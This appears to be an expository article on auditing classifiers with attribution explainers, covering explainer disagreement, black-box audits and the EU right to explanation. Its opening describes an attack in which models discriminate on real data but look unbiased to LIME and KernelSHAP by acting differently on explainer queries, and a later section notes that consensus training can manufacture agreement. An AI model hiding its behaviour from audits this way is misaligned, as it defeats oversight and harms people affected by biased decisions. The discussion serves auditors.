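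A developer could also hide the behaviour on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but appear unbiased in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. The attack works because both explainers query the model on unnatural inputs, and a model can learn to behave differently on those. Gradient methods can also mislead, because for certain networks a tiny change to the input can greatly alter the gradient scores while barely changing the prediction. Swapped comments should be harder to exploit, because they look like the comments the classifier handles every day.

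Sarpong and Commey also list three kinds of claim that they found in applied papers and that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, such as a disease. Their warning seems right about the second and third claims. It is too broad about the first, because occlusion does intervene on the model's input and record the result, but occlusion can't show anything about the world outside the model.

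### Audits that depended on the explainer

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues recommend combining several explainers, but they used only SHAP to examine the classifier's errors in the general pathological conditions category. From the SHAP explanations they identified three causes of failure: oversensitivity to single words, overlap in meaning between categories, and a loss of coherence in the attributions. The five explainers had agreed least on the abstract from this category, so Occlusion or Input×Gradient might have pointed to other words in the same misclassified abstracts. Oversensitivity to single words is easy to check by deleting the suspect word and seeing whether the error goes away.

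Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used two explainers on a harmful-content classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. The model classified 94 percent of them correctly, only slightly better than the 92 percent it would have reached by labeling every comment harmless. It caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

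On the comments that Dhara and Sheth selected, SHAP put most of the credit on a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread it over many. An auditor who used only SHAP would probably report that the classifier reacts to trigger words, while one who used only Integrated Gradients might report that it uses the whole comment.

Dhara and Sheth take the spread-out scores as a sign that Integrated Gradients captures context that SHAP misses. They may be right, but a noisy method would also spread its scores. For one harmless comment, the top three tokens under Integrated Gradients were "away", "war" and "to". Dhara and Sheth measure neither agreement nor faithfulness, and they name no baseline or placeholder when describing the methods, so the contrast could come from the settings. They also treat SHAP's focus on trigger words in false alarms as a weakness of SHAP. If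 the classifier did react to those words, SHAP's attributions were correct and the fault lay with the classifier.

A comparison between models is even easier to misread when each model has its own explainer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) studied four image networks that classify maps of defects on semiconductor wafers. It first paired each network with the explainer that suited its design, using Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, for ViT-Tiny and the gradient-based Grad-CAM for the other three. It then applied to all four the same perturbation-based explainer, RISE, which blacks out random parts of the image 4,000 times.

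The deletion test removes pixels in the order the explainer ranks them and averages the predicted class's probability over the removal steps. A lower average means that the explainer ranked influential pixels higher.

| Network | Own explainer | RISE | Own explainer, test blurs pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
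| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny looks far easier to explain than DenseNet121 when each model has its own explainer. The gap nearly disappears when both use RISE, so most of it came from the explainers. The last column shows the first test repeated with blurred pixels instead of zeros, and there ViT-Tiny drops from first place to third.

RISE had an advantage here because it sets pixels to zero, just as the test does. That can't be the full explanation, because on a second set of images, of manufactured objects, RISE did worse than the usual explainer for three of the four networks. Its results on that set ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, so using the same explainer for every model removes one source of confusion but does not guarantee that the models will look alike.

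The ResNet's accuracy, averaged over the nine classes, was 90 percent, and RISE found pixels whose removal quickly destroyed its predictions. Yet Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Someone auditing by eye with only Grad-CAM could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the defects.

### Auditing a model from outside

Many auditors can reach a model only through an API, so they have to rely on perturbation-based explainers.

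For a yes-or-no question, it is enough if the API returns the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The softmax's denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in a difference of logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$$

An outside auditor can therefore recover the difference between two logits exactly and measure how it changes when a word is removed. If the API returns only text, the auditor can run each version of the prompt many times and count the answers. With a hundred runs per version, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points for each estimated probability and up to about 7 for the difference between two versions, so the auditor will miss small effects.

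Some auditors use an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Using 3,270 yes-or-no questions, they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, recorded the change in the contrast above, and correlated these changes between models over about 27,500 removed sentences.

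Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.45 for these attributions and 0.72 for the predictions. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the median for attributions was 0.40, with a range from 0.03 to 0.56. Even the best stand-in therefore left more than 40 percent of the variation in the closed model's attributions unexplained.

Models agree more on predictions than on attributions partly because two models that both know the answer will both favour the correct one, "yes" or "no". This alone produces a high correlation between their predictions, so at most part of the gap can come from models reaching the same answers in different ways. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the predictions was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions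 that both models answered correctly, agreement on attributions was higher than agreement on predictions.

Looking inside the stand-in model did not help much. Attention weights were very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention weights were almost no help in predicting which sentences mattered to another. A signal can therefore be similar across models and still be useless for the audit.

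The study compares the effects of removing sentences, which an auditor can measure directly on the closed model if it returns probabilities. An open stand-in would be most useful for gradient scores, but outsiders can't check whether its scores match the closed model's. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models returned no probabilities. An attribution from an open model is best treated as a hint about which words to swap or delete in the closed one.

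### A procedure with several explainers

An auditor who has a choice of methods can get much more out of them than a single ranking:

1. Write down the question and the result that would count as a yes, before running anything.
2. Fix the model version, the output, the scored units and the baseline, and keep them the same for every explainer that has the setting.
3. Choose explainers that examine different neighbourhoods as well as explainers from different families.
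4. Run every explainer that samples at random with several seeds.
5. Compare the agreement between explainers with the level expected by chance.
6. Edit the text and run the model again.

The advice to choose different neighbourhoods matters, since people who want a second opinion on a SHAP result tend to pick a gradient method because it works so differently. On $0.5a + bcd$, one auditor might use SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and another occlusion and Input×Gradient. Each has one explainer from each family and finds perfect agreement, but the first auditor flags the group word and the second clears it. Only an auditor who combines a method that measures one change at the full text with a method that averages along the whole path would notice a problem.

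If occlusion and SHAP disagree even though they use the same baseline, some of the words interact in their effect on the model's output. Deleting pairs of words would then show which ones.

KernelSHAP's results can vary with the random seed, just as any measurement can vary when repeated. If the group word ranks first in only three of five runs with different seeds, its rank is uncertain, and a disagreement with another explainer over that word means little.

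In comments of 20 words, a random ranking would put the group word first 5 percent of the time, or in about 10 of 200 comments. An explainer that puts it first in 30 does so more often than chance would predict. If two explainers each put it first in 30 comments, about four or five comments would appear in both sets even if the sets were unrelated, so an overlap of five doesn't confirm the finding.

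Edit tests also need a comparison. Suppose swapping the group name changes the decision on 12 comments out of 200, and swapping one weekday for another in similar comments changes 10 decisions. This suggests that the classifier is sensitive to almost any edit. The direction of the changes can still reveal a problem. If 11 of the 12 go from harmless to harmful when the comment names one particular group, and the weekday swaps change decisions in both directions, the classifier probably treats that group differently.

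Sarpong and Commey propose a similar check before anyone reports that two explainers disagree. The analyst should confirm that both explain the same output in the same units, compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. A difference counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps. The check is sound, but a substantive difference does not have to mean that one of the methods is wrong. Occlusion and SHAP pass every step on $0.5a + bcd$ and still rank the words differently, because each correctly computes a different quantity.

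### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey also proposed a checklist of ten items that studies relying on attributions should report. The right-hand column shows how each item applies to the audit of the group word.

| Item | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Model, training and explained output | Classifier version, and the logit for "harmful" |
| Units and display of scores | Whole words, signed scores, no special tokens |
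| Baseline | Mask token |
| Meaning of absence, or distribution of altered inputs | Masked words, with no gaps closed |
| Path or sampling design | Random orders of adding words |
| Axioms that hold and fail | SHAP scores add up, occlusion scores need not |
| Sample size, seeds and uncertainty | 25 orders, five seeds, spread of the word's rank |
| Sanity check | Scores after randomising the model's weights |
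| Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness with two placeholders, and scores after small edits |
| Known failure modes | Redundant words that occlusion misses |

If a study reports this information, and not just that it used SHAP, another auditor could repeat the analysis, and a reader could see why a second study reached a different result.

The list has gaps in the areas that matter most to an audit. It includes the explained output but not the decision that depends on the result, so a study could complete all ten items and still apply the top-rank rule. It also omits any natural edit of the text, and its faithfulness item is circular in the same way as removal tests. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal and derive it from the mathematics of the methods, not from trials with auditors.

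### Explainers that agree and are still wrong

Even when most explainers agree, they can mislead an auditor. For $a - 2ab$, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the group word an attribution of exactly zero, which is misleading if the auditor wants to know what deleting the word would do. Explainers that share a baseline can also share its faults, so some of their agreement may only reflect how the classifier reacts to mask tokens.

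Some people average the scores instead, but the explainers measure different quantities, so the result depends on which ones are included. In the earlier example, $0.5a + bcd$, suppose each explainer's scores are rescaled to add up to 1. Averaging SHAP with occlusion gives $a$ a score of 0.24 and each other word 0.25, so $a$ comes last. Adding Integrated Gradients raises $a$ to 0.27 and lowers the others to 0.24, so $a$ comes first. Adding Input×Gradient as well puts $a$ last again. The average also has no meaning of its own, since it is neither the effect of deleting a word nor a share of the output.

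A developer can even produce agreement by training for it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a second goal to the usual training of a network, so that the quantity to minimise became

$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The disagreement term is small when the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients give correlated scores, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight relative to accuracy. The experiments used small networks and three tabular datasets.

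Consensus training increased agreement between explainers, including explainers not used in the training. On house-price data, SmoothGrad and LIME put 56 percent of feature pairs in the same order after normal training and 79 percent after consensus training, where chance would give 50 percent. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points on one of the other datasets, but remained more accurate than a linear model.

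Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that this happens because the easiest way for a network to match its slope at the input to its average slope along the path from the baseline is to keep its slope almost constant, which makes it more nearly linear. Most explainers have to agree on a linear model, so at least some of the gain may be genuine, because the new network may be easier to describe with one list of scores.

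Still, the study says that consensus does not make a model more interpretable, and agreement does not prove that the scores are right. The training rewards agreement between two explainers on the kind of data used for training, not a correct answer to the auditor's question, so a network could satisfy it and still treat groups differently. It also makes disagreement a less useful warning sign, because an auditor who sees the explainers agree can't tell whether the task was simple or the developer trained for agreement. The training produces a new model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made. The study did not test this training on transformers.

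### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, other than under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

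The article names no explanation method and concerns the decision as a whole. When a company uses a transformer to sort job applications, a list of token scores might explain why one application got a low score, but it would not show where the company set the cut-off or whether a person reviewed the result. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is a much higher standard than a plausible set of highlighted words.

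According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the Act. The rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements for them, now apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

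Article 86 belongs to a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on the wording alone, its right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk are not yet in force. A company might therefore argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027. The consolidated text does not explicitly settle the point, and anyone who relies on the right before then is likely to face a dispute.

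EU data protection law already provides a related right. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

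The ruling doesn't name a method either, but it does mention that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. That is closer to editing the input than to listing attributions. Someone who learns that the company would have approved the contract at a different address can check the address and contest its use. They couldn't tell from a SHAP score for the address whether a different one would have changed the decision.

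Since neither text names a method, the organisation that must provide the explanation normally chooses it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a basic weakness of such explanations when the two sides have opposing interests, because whoever chooses the explainer can largely choose the result. In the audit of the group word, the company would submit occlusion scores and the complainant would submit SHAP scores, and both could report their scores truthfully.

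The company can also choose the settings. Two explainers, three baselines and two choices of output make 12 combinations. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of ranking the group word first, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one did not, and the company needs only one. Real settings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. A regulator can limit this freedom by fixing the explainer and its settings before anyone sees the scores, or by asking for the model's output on edited texts that the regulator chooses.
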